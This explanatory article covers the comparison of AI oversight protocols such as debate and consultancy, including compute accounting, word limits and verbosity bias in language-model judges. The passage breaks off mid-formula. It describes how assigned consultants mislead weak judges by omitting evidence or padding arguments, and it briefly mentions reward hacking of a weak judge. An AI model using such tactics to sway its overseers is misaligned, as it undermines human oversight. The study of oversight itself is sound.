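# Equalizing compute, turns and argument length when comparing AI oversight protocols

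## Oversight protocols and how they are compared

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge uses the output of stronger AI systems to decide which answer to a question is correct. The judge may be a person or a smaller language model. In debate, the best-known protocol, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent. Researchers rank the protocols by running them on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right.

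The protocols differ in the resources they use as well as in their structure. A debate has two speakers, so it may use more computation, give the judge more to read and run for longer than a protocol with one. If judges do better with debate, the cause may be the opposing speaker or the extra resources.

### Why the judge is the weaker party

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, list ordinary cases where they may not: checking a graduate-level physics solution takes expertise, checking a literature review takes a lot of time, and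 finding a race condition (a bug that depends on the order in which parts of a program run) takes careful reasoning. When raters cannot tell true from false, training rewards answers that merely sound true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The same weakness appears outside training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

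Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. An equally capable opponent has every reason to find and explain the flaw in a clever argument, so the judge does not have to find it. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether this holds for real judges is an empirical question. It is awkward to test because the experimenter must know the right answer to score a judge, and nobody knows the right answer to questions that are beyond human checking. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and handicap the judge.

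One way to handicap the judge is to let only the speakers read a document that contains the answer, although the judge may be just as capable otherwise. The alternative is to show everyone the same material and use a weaker model as judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both across nine tasks, and the choice mattered a good deal. When an article was hidden, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than when answering alone. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none.

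The difference probably arises because a judge who cannot see the document depends on the speakers for all evidence, while a judge who can work on the problem unaided may do about as well by ignoring them. This makes hidden-text experiments sensitive but somewhat unrepresentative. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that part of debate's advantage in these experiments comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. The gap between people and very capable AI is also likely to involve reasoning and knowledge, not just a missing document.

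### One question under four protocols

Much of the evidence comes from QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a set of multiple-choice reading questions. Michael and colleagues used it with human debaters and a story hidden from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues adopted this design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), replacing the human debaters with language models.

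Their stories are science fiction from Project Gutenberg with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges are unlikely to have read them. The researchers kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the "best distractor", which is the wrong answer that readers had marked as most tempting. To get questions that were hard but answerable, they kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds had answered correctly.

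One question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, which is correct, they go prospecting, find no radioactivity and enjoy a lunch together. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

In **direct question answering**, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, with no help from a stronger model. This baseline shows how well a judge can do with guesswork and background knowledge. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues measured accuracy of 60% for people and 48% for language models, where chance is 50%. In the paper that introduced the dataset, people who could read the story scored 89% on its hard questions.

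In **consultancy**, a single model, the consultant, reads the whole story and is assigned one of the two answers to defend. The judge sees the question, both answers and what the consultant writes, and in most versions can question the consultant between arguments. The judge's only protection against invention is a simple program that compares the quotations the consultant marks with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Exact matches appear to the judge as verified, and the judge is told to trust only those.

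Verifying quotes stops a consultant from inventing evidence but not from leaving it out. A consultant defending answer B could quote Eddie's explanation of isotopes word for word and omit where he gave it. The judge would have to think to ask, and even that may not be enough. In another published transcript, the question was why nobody in town knew a man named Haron Gorka. He was an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name, and kept quoting townspeople who had never heard of him. The judge asked whether he might be a visitor from space with an alias, but the consultant never produced the line in the story about visiting every habitable star system. The judge settled on the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

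**Debate.** Two models read the story and each defends one answer. In each round, both write an argument at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript. In an interactive version, the judge can also comment after each round. In the debate about Teena, the model defending B opened with Eddie's lecture on isotopes. In the second round, the model defending A replied that the lecture took place at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The model defending B could then say little except that Teena's education went on throughout the story. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence and mentioned the dinner.

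**Double consultancy.** Arnesen and colleagues added this protocol to study the components of debate separately. Two consultants read the story and each defends one answer without seeing what the other has written. The judge reads both sets of arguments together. For the question about Teena, the judge would read about the prospecting and the lunch from one consultant and the isotopes from the other. The consultant for A, however, would not know that the other was relying on the isotope lecture, and would have no particular reason to bring up the dinner.

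The difference between debate and double consultancy therefore shows how much the speakers' replies to each other improve accuracy. In their hidden-text experiments on QuALITY, Arnesen and colleagues found that double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage there seems to come from the judge hearing both sides, and less from rebuttal.

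### Judge accuracy, and why the consultant argues both ways

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. It is simple to measure for debate. Two copies of the same model argue against each other, so neither side has the more skilful speaker, and the experimenter checks the verdicts against the known answers.

Consultancy needs more care, because the verdict depends heavily on which answer the consultant happens to defend. Khan and colleagues run it for both answers and take the mean:

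judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when it defends the wrong one)

Testing a judge on equal numbers of consultancies in which the consultant is right and wrong avoids rewarding gullibility. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% when the consultant is right and 0% when it is wrong, which averages to 50%, no better than chance. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they fine-tuned it for judging, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. A judge who agreed at that rate regardless of the truth would score 72% on one half and 28% on the other, again averaging 50%. If the experimenters had run only the consultancies in which the consultant was right, that judge would have scored 72% overall.

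Michael and colleagues, who introduced the baseline, give two reasons for the even split. It makes consultancy comparable to debate, where the judge also starts with two answers that are equally likely to be correct. It also represents a worst case of RLHF, in which the model being rated would argue for falsehoods and the rater cannot tell.

Making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time is unrealistic, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. On their hidden-text tasks the consultant preferred the correct answer on 88% of questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 88%. Their judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Consultancy results are therefore hard to interpret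 without knowing whether the consultant was assigned its answer or chose it.

### A gap of ten points

In the main human experiment of Khan and colleagues, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, in which the consultant was assigned an answer that was wrong half the time. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues had earlier found the same ten-point difference with human debaters (84% against 74%), but it disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead.

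The difference between debate and consultancy seems to come from the opponent, and Khan and colleagues found direct evidence for this. They reviewed every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent would have had a motive to supply that evidence. The most common fault in the failed debates, found in 67% of them, was that the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

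But adding an opponent also adds other things, and each could raise the judge's accuracy without any help from the clash of arguments:

- **More text.** Two speakers writing at the same length as one give the judge twice as much to read. When the story is hidden, each further quotation is another piece of it, and Michael and colleagues observe that a debate without end could reveal the whole text. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer arguments whatever their quality, a tendency known as verbosity bias.
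- **More model calls.** Every round of debate needs an argument from two speakers. The same computation, spent on consultancy, might have improved that too.
- **More rounds.** A longer exchange offers more chances for the decisive passage to surface.
- **Better-selected arguments.** Experimenters often draft several arguments and show the judge only the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive. A protocol with more drafts to choose from shows its judge stronger arguments.
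- **More judging time.** Two conflicting cases may simply hold a judge's attention for longer than one smooth one.

Khan and colleagues controlled for several of these. They ran both protocols for three rounds, capped the speakers' words at the same total and selected every argument from the same number of drafts, though a debate still used two models to write arguments and a consultancy used one. Readers can't learn any of this from the two percentages alone. Extra resources also don't always make a protocol look better, since better-selected arguments made consultants more persuasive and their judges less accurate.

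The 88% also dates from 2024 and comes from a single reading task, with models that have long been superseded. Studies from 2026 on other tasks have mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics and hid no text from the judge. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

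On code and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairings of models and made no difference for the other two. Standard debate did worse on expert-level questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where judges reached 49.2% with it and 62.1% with a protocol that lets the speakers change their minds. The most encouraging recent result concerns training rather than single verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics under a weaker AI judge, and the model learned to exploit the judge's errors more slowly with a critic than without one.

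## What each protocol spends, and what can be held equal

The compute needed to reach a verdict depends on five quantities. Experimenters choose four of them before they start: the number of speakers (S), rounds (R), drafts per argument (N) and words per argument (L). Models also usually plan an argument in private reasoning that the judge never sees, and the number of words in that reasoning (H) is harder to control.

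### The cost of one verdict

A transcript contains S × R arguments, so

words the judge reads = S × R × L

The speakers write each argument N times, with new hidden reasoning for every draft:

words the speakers write = S × R × N × (L + H)

In a three-round debate with 100-word arguments, the judge reads 600 words. If the debaters write 150 words of hidden reasoning before each argument and submit their only draft, they write 1,500 words between them. If they choose each argument from 16 drafts, each with its own hidden reasoning, they write 24,000 words, but the judge still reads 600, so the length of the transcript doesn't reflect the difference.

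Models also have to read. Before each argument, a speaker's prompt includes the source text, if there is one, and all the earlier arguments. If the source text has T words, the total over all speakers and rounds is

words the speakers read = S × R × T + S² × L × R(R − 1)/2

The second term, rereading the transcript, grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Matching protocols by the number of model calls ignores this term. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) studies multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question without a separate judge. The paper compares three agents talking for three rounds with nine independent answers from the same model. Both use nine calls, but the debating agents reread a growing transcript in the later rounds.

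How researchers count the prompt also matters when a speaker writes several drafts. A provider can process the prompt once for all the drafts or again for each one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which compares ways of checking solutions to mathematics problems, counts a prompt once for 16 completions and adds up input, output and reasoning tokens over all stages. This seems sensible, as long as researchers apply the same rule to every protocol.

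Choosing among the drafts also takes compute. A preference model, which rates how persuasive the drafts are, makes S × R × N calls if it scores each draft separately. Each call processes the transcript and returns a single token. Kenton and colleagues instead prompted their debater model to pick the most persuasive of four drafts.

Finally, the judge reads, reasons and, in consultancy, usually asks questions. A judge model that asks a question after each of the first two rounds reads the growing transcript three times. With 300-word arguments, it reads 300 + 600 + 900 = 1,800 words of argument, although the finished transcript contains only 900.

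All these figures are per verdict, and an experiment can use a different amount of compute. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy for both answers to each question, because their measure of accuracy requires it. Together the two runs used as many drafts as one debate, but an overseer using consultancy in practice would need only one run. Controls for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, can also add compute. Khan and colleagues showed the judge the same debate again with the answers swapped, which doubles only the judging. Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reversed order, which doubles the speakers' work too, and found no significant change in average accuracy.

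### A worked count

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues ran both protocols for three rounds and selected each argument from 16 drafts. They asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They asked consultants for 200 words and accepted 140 to 300. Because some drafts would miss these limits, they generated 48 candidates per argument, three for each draft they needed. The table counts all 48 as drafts.

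| Per verdict | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in the transcript | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Most the judge can read | 6 × 150 = 900 words | 3 × 300 = 900 words |
| Drafts | 6 × 48 = 288 | 3 × 48 = 144 |
| Draft arguments at target length | 288 × 100 = 28,800 words | 144 × 200 = 28,800 words |
| Hidden reasoning | 288 × H words | 144 × H words |
| Preference-model scores | 6 × 16 = 96 | 3 × 16 = 48 |
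| Story, counted once per argument | 6 × 7,000 = 42,000 tokens | 3 × 7,000 = 21,000 tokens |

The draft arguments have the same total length because debate has twice as many speakers and each writes half as much. Hidden reasoning has no such length limit. The prompts asked debaters and consultants to plan in three or four similar steps, so H was probably about the same for both. If H was 100 words, the debaters wrote 57,600 words in all, a third more than the consultant's 43,200. If it was 1,000 words, which is not much for a current reasoning model, the totals were 316,800 and 172,800. The longer the models think before they write, the closer debate comes to using twice as many words as a consultancy of the same length.

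Processing the story may take more compute than generating everything the speakers write. If the provider processed the story again for every draft, the debaters would read about 2 million tokens per verdict and the consultant about 1 million. The draft arguments total perhaps 40,000 tokens in either protocol.

The comparison behind debate's ten-point lead with human judges therefore left the computation unequal, so it can't rule out that the extra computation caused the lead.

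### Equalizing one cost changes another

Researchers could offset debate's extra drafts by letting the consultant choose each argument from 32 drafts instead of 16. Both protocols would then use 288 drafts, 96 preference scores and the same amount of hidden reasoning. But the consultant would write 57,600 words of draft arguments against the debaters' 28,800, and the judge would see consultant arguments chosen from twice as many drafts as the debaters'. Halving the debaters' drafts would also equalize the number of drafts, but the debaters' arguments would still be chosen from half as many drafts as the consultant's.

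A neater solution is to let the consultant speak six times, with a target of 100 words each time. Both protocols then have 600 words of transcript at target length, 288 drafts, 28,800 words of draft arguments, 96 preference scores and six readings of the story. Only the number of rounds differs much. The consultancy has twice as many because two debaters can write at the same time, while a consultant must finish one argument before starting the next. The judge therefore gets five opportunities to ask a question between rounds instead of two. "Equal turns" can mean equal rounds or equal numbers of arguments, but not both when one protocol has one speaker and the other has two.

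Kenton and colleagues gave consultants and debaters the same limit of 150 words per turn for three rounds, so the judge could read up to 900 words in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. They describe choosing the best of four drafts only for debaters. If their consultants wrote one draft per argument, a debate took 24 drafts and a consultancy took three.

### Limits, actual use and units

Speakers often use less than their limit, and the shortfall differs between protocols. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave a single answer, a vote among three answers and a debate with seven calls the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. In the debates, rebuttals used about 85% of their allowance, but closing statements and the moderator's verdict used about 15%. On some datasets, debate still used more of its allowance than voting did. The count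 also leaves out prompt tokens, which understates the compute used by debate in particular, because its speakers have the most to reread.

Hidden reasoning is especially hard to measure in commercial models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found the providers' token counts too unreliable for matching systems. When the requested budget for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash model rose from 100 tokens to 10,000, one count of the tokens used rose only from 89 to 1,267. The study therefore matches systems by requested budget. Others can reproduce this method, but two systems with the same budget may still use different amounts of compute.

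Even with good measurements, the gap between protocols depends on the unit. Elasky and colleagues estimated the tokens, time and money their protocols used. On logic puzzles with Gemini models, a debate used 1.5 times as many tokens as a consultancy and cost 2.2 times as much. With Claude Opus models, it used 1.2 times as many tokens and took 1.4 times as long, but cost only about 5% more. One likely reason the token and cost ratios differ is that a large speaker model's tokens can cost much more than a small judge's. Equalizing tokens in the Gemini experiment would still have left a large difference in dollar cost.

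### Four questions a comparison can answer

Since no design equalizes everything, the right one depends on what researchers want to know.

Understanding why debate works requires knowing whether an opponent helps when the judge reads the same amount. This means fixing S × R × L and letting the computation differ. Khan and colleagues used this control in their sixth experiment with human judges, to rule out that debate won because its transcripts were longer. It is the right control for that purpose, and it treats the extra drafts and hidden reasoning as part of having an opponent.

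A developer with thousands of answers to check is more likely to care which protocol gives better verdicts for the same compute. Consultancy should then get the compute that debate uses on its second speaker, but the comparison would still be unfair to consultancy if that compute were wasted. Generating more drafts to choose from would be a poor use of it, since better-selected arguments made consultancy less accurate. Longer reasoning or several independent verdicts might do better.

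Matching the compute can reverse a conclusion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that, averaged over 23 models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Against a majority vote among nine independent answers, debate had no lead on any of the three, and voting won on one by 2.3 points. These systems have no weaker judge, so the result doesn't carry over directly to oversight.

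A fixed budget also makes reading compete with thinking. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models a group of n agents that each have a window of W tokens. The question takes up q tokens, fixed overhead takes c, and each message from another agent takes m. What remains for reasoning is

room to think = W − q − c − (n − 1) × m

Every added agent therefore leaves each of the others m fewer tokens for reasoning. This hardly matters when the window is large, but when it is small, the agents run out of room to reach an answer, and a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one.

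When people are the judges, their time is probably the scarcest resource, so the better protocol is the one that gives better verdicts per hour of judging. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of more than nine minutes each. Whether the speakers wrote 144 drafts or 288 makes no difference to the judges. Equal word counts are only a rough substitute for equal time, since weighing two conflicting accounts may take longer than reading one. In the interactive versions, judges also waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

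Identical settings can favour one protocol, so they may not show which performs best when each uses its own best settings. With Khan and colleagues' model judges, more rounds helped consultancy but not debate, while more drafts helped only debate. Using three rounds and 16 drafts for both therefore treats them equally, but probably doesn't test consultancy at its best.

Some settings take almost no extra compute but still affect the results. Elasky and colleagues first told their judge to treat the defence of an answer as biased and to work through its own check. They then tried a simpler prompt without these instructions on one of their pairs of Qwen models. Consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to judging correct and incorrect answers well. Debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847, so its lead fell by about half. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the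 simpler prompt lowered both protocols' scores, partly because the judge produced more malformed verdicts. Evidently, the best settings have to be found separately for each model. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning each protocol, using questions they won't include in the final comparison.

### When extra text is part of how debate helps

The extra text in a debate may be one of the ways debate helps, since an opponent needs words to present evidence. The discussion so far has treated length only as something that could give debate an unfair advantage.

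Statisticians call a variable on the path from a cause to its effect a mediator. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a study that compares only patients with equal blood pressure will make the drug look useless. Fixing the length of the transcript could similarly hide some of the effect of debate.

There is good evidence that quotations matter when the judge can't see the story. Khan and colleagues tested model judges with arguments alone, quotations alone and both together. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that verified quotations contribute more to accuracy than the arguments around them. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied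 mostly on quotations.

A little algebra shows what equalizing removes. Let A(debate, 900) be judge accuracy with a 900-word debate, and so on. Then

A(debate, 900) − A(consultancy, 450) = [A(debate, 900) − A(consultancy, 900)] + [A(consultancy, 900) − A(consultancy, 450)]

The left side compares the protocols under Kenton and colleagues' word limits, where debate's second speaker adds text. Khan and colleagues' limits isolate the difference between the protocols at 900 words. The last bracket is what consultancy would gain from the additional text without an opponent. If that gain is positive, equal lengths shrink debate's lead. The gain could also be negative, because more text gives a consultant defending a wrong answer more room to mislead, and equal lengths would then increase the lead. The two studies used different models and tasks, so subtracting one result from the other would not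 give the gain.

The case for equalizing argument length is that it is easy to lengthen a consultancy without adding an opponent. If a longer consultancy gives verdicts as good as a debate's, the second speaker is unnecessary. When lengths differ, verbosity bias also makes it hard to tell whether the evidence or the amount of text changed a verdict.

The argument against equal length is that an opponent adds information the other speaker would rather leave out. The consultant who hid Haron Gorka's visits to other star systems would not have revealed them if given another 450 words. An overseer who adopts debate gets this extra evidence, and a comparison at equal length may understate that benefit. Tight limits can also leave debaters too little room to quote evidence. Khan and colleagues estimate in their prompt that a short paragraph with one quotation takes about 100 words, but if each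 protocol had only 450 words, each debater would have 75 per argument.

Transcripts of equal length can still contain different evidence. In a 900-word debate, the opponent chooses half of the text and can use it to quote the passage the other side avoided. Khan and colleagues' control therefore removes debate's advantage of having more text, but the opponent still chooses some of that text. Debate's lead under that control is good evidence that the opponent contributes more than extra words. Giving both protocols the same quotations would go too far, because on a hidden-text task it would remove most of what an opponent is there to provide.

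Equal length is therefore better for explaining why debate works, while natural length, with the resources used reported, is better for deciding whether to use debate. Researchers can do both by running each protocol at several lengths, which lets them measure every term in the equation.

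## Argument and transcript length

A longer transcript can help a judge by providing more evidence. It can also sway the judge without adding evidence, because a long argument looks thorough. This second effect is called verbosity bias, and a comparison of protocols should exclude it.

In consultancy, the two effects leave different traces. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from the consultant, and b the share of wrong ones. The usual formula for accuracy in consultancy then becomes

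judge accuracy = ½ × (a + 1 − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

Suppose half the answers in a consultancy experiment are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 65%. If longer arguments merely impress the judge, these acceptance rates might rise to 90% and 60%, leaving accuracy at 65%. If the extra text contains useful evidence, the rates might move to 90% and 40%, raising accuracy to 75%. Researchers should report both acceptance rates because accuracy alone can hide verbosity bias in consultancy.

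Elasky and colleagues found that, on code and logic problems, the judge agreed with an answer more often when the model that wrote it also defended it. This happened whether or not the answer was right, so the defense persuaded the judge but did little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

In debate, both debaters usually write about the same amount, so a judge's bias toward long arguments gives neither an advantage. The bias matters when one debater writes more than the other.

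### Longer arguments win more debates

Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament. They told GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, which made six debaters, and set them against each other on 291 QuALITY questions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

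expected win rate of player 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters' ratings rose markedly with word count. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. Each debater argues for both right and wrong answers, so the rating measures how well it persuades the judge, whether or not its answer is right.

The researchers attribute this to verbosity bias, but the tournament alone can't prove it. The debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and a 300-word argument has room for about three quotations, while a 100-word argument has room for about one. A judge can sensibly prefer the argument with more evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test arguments that are longer but contain no more evidence.

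The judge's preference also made it hard to tell whether the debaters were improving. One way to strengthen an argument is critique-and-refinement. A second model that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft in response. The rewritten arguments won more often than the originals. But they were often much longer, because the debaters added material to answer the critique, so Khan and colleagues couldn't say whether the arguments had become better or only longer.

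With a word limit enforced, critique-and-refinement still made debaters more persuasive than a single unrefined draft, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. The critiques also had to be limited to two bullet points, because debaters who received five tried to address them all and ignored the word limit. Even then, refined arguments tended to be longer than others within the permitted range.

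### Enforcing a word limit

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues restated the target word count just before the model wrote, and a program then rejected candidate arguments outside the permitted length range. If too few passed, the program added back enough rejected candidates to reach the required number and cut those that were too long. When a cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation marks so that it could still check the quoted words against the story. It also labelled the argument as truncated.

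The researchers chose a range of 70 to 150 words for debaters' arguments after measuring how closely models keep to a target length. GPT-4-Turbo stayed near the target, while Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. If the prompt alone had set the length, some debaters would have had longer arguments because they were worse at following instructions.

The cap of 900 words per transcript does not count any questions the judge asks the consultant. The allowed range for argument length is also loose, since it permits both a 70-word argument and a 150-word one, which is more than twice as long. A study that relies on such a range should also report the average length under each protocol.

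A length limit may also change the quality of the speakers' arguments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that telling a model to keep its text short can make it less persuasive. If so, a 100-word target may hamper debaters more than a 200-word target hampers consultants.

### Tests with human judges

Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with people before their main one, and at first they enforced no word limits. The fifth experiment tested the effect of length directly, comparing arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words over 32 questions and 578 judgements. The sixth was the first to equalize transcript length, by giving the consultant twice as many words as each debater.

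Debate beat consultancy in every experiment except the fourth, which had only debates. When people judged finished debates without taking part, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments. The researchers changed the models, prompts and questions between experiments as well as the length, so this narrow range doesn't show that length has no effect.

The sixth experiment, with 318 judgements on only 16 questions, is too small to settle much by itself. If half of the judgements were on debates, and accuracy was around 90% with debate and 80% with consultancy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 8 percentage points either way. Even that interval assumes the judgements were independent, but each question received about 20 of them, so one or two unusual questions could have changed the result considerably.

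The main experiment is better evidence on the same point because it used the same limits with about three times as many questions and judgements. Debate's lead was statistically significant both when people read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could take part (p = 0.048). Longer transcripts are therefore unlikely to explain why people judged debates more accurately on this task.

People may not mind longer arguments, either. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey after the fourth experiment, 56% said longer debate arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference.

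### Limits per speaker and per transcript

Kenton and colleagues also limited argument length to curb verbosity bias, but they set the limit only in the prompt and applied it to each speaker rather than to the whole transcript. The table shows the maximum length each study's limits allow over three rounds.

| | Words per argument | Words per speaker | Words the judge reads from speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
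| Khan and colleagues, debate | 150 | 450 | 900 |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 300 | 900 | 900 |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | 150 | 450 | 900 |
| Kenton and colleagues, consultancy | 150 | 450 | 450 |

A limit per speaker gives each model the same space to argue, while a limit on the whole transcript equalizes how much the judge reads. Both Michael et al. and Khan et al. doubled the consultant's limit.

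Either choice can favour debate. Under Kenton and colleagues' limits, the judge may get more evidence from a debate. Under Khan and colleagues' limits, a consultant defending a wrong answer has twice as much space per argument as a debater, and longer arguments were more persuasive in their tournament. If much of that effect was verbosity bias, the extra space would have helped wrong consultants mislead the judge, but it would also have helped right ones convince the judge. In the formula for consultancy accuracy, these effects would roughly cancel unless wrong consultants gained more.

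The unequal text may have made little difference to Kenton and colleagues' results. They also ran both protocols for a single round, which removes about two-thirds of the text, and found no significant effect on accuracy. Doubling the consultant's text might therefore not have mattered much either. But a protocol with fewer rounds differs in more than length, so this is weak evidence.

### Verbosity bias in newer judges

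GPT-4-Turbo, the judge in the tournament, dates from 2023. Researchers have since tested many more models as judges, mostly by asking them to choose between two answers to a question.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two kinds of answer pairs to separate the effect of added information from the effect of length alone. In the first, a model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In the second, a program had cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. Every judge chose the complete version over the cut one at least 88% of the time.

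Judges differed in whether they preferred the expanded answers. Soumik scored each judge by how often it preferred the longer version minus how often it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. There were only 50 expanded pairs, and a single model wrote the padding.

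The kind of padding matters. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair where the two answers were equal in quality. Obvious filler, however, counted against an answer. The appearance of substance therefore seems to sway a judge, and a word limit doesn't prevent this because a debater can fill 150 words with impressive but empty text.

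Across 15 judges, Xu and colleagues found the bias strong in several cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found even less. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human ratings, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

GPT-4o-mini's measured preference for longer answers varies widely between tests. Its correlation in that study was close to zero, at 0.0103, but it chose the elaborated answer every time in Xu and colleagues' pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that the model's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points above that of human annotators.

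One possible explanation is that judges rely on length mainly when they have little else to go on. The answers in MT-Bench differ in quality as well as length, while Xu and colleagues removed every difference except the elaboration. Consistent with this, *PRIMEAPE* found that when annotators considered two responses equally good but the judge picked one anyway, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. If this explanation is right, the bias should be worst on questions the judge can't assess unaided, which are the questions oversight protocols are for.

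Some recent studies find large effects of length but don't show how much of the effect is bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one dataset and 3.00 places better on six-turn conversations. The study compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, but the longer answers may have ranked higher because they were better.

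The capable models' good results may not apply to oversight experiments, which use weak judges on purpose. Kenton and colleagues' judges included Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5, which are closer to the cheap models that showed the bias than to the best current ones. Researchers should test the judge they plan to use, with pairs like Soumik's, before deciding how strictly to control length.

Length can also make judging harder without favouring either side. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three of them, but on a fourth it didn't, and some judges did better with longer outputs. A researcher therefore can't assume that doubling a transcript will help or hurt the judge.

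Studies of persuasion have found results similar to the tournament's. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of messages that one model wrote to persuade another. Longer messages usually changed more answers, especially on objective questions, though the effect could weaken when messages were very long.

The evidence on people is less clear. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models wrote much longer messages than human persuaders. Word count seemed to explain part of the models' advantage when the researchers analysed it alone, but not when they included other features of the text. The apparent effect of length may therefore have come from something correlated with it, such as fuller explanations.

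All of these studies use pairs of answers or one-sided messages. In a debate, an opponent can point out that a long argument is empty, so the bias may be weaker there than in consultancy.

### Correcting for length afterwards

Researchers can let speakers write freely and correct the results statistically instead of limiting length. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by having a judge model compare their answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

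Their correction first fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

chance of winning = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I)

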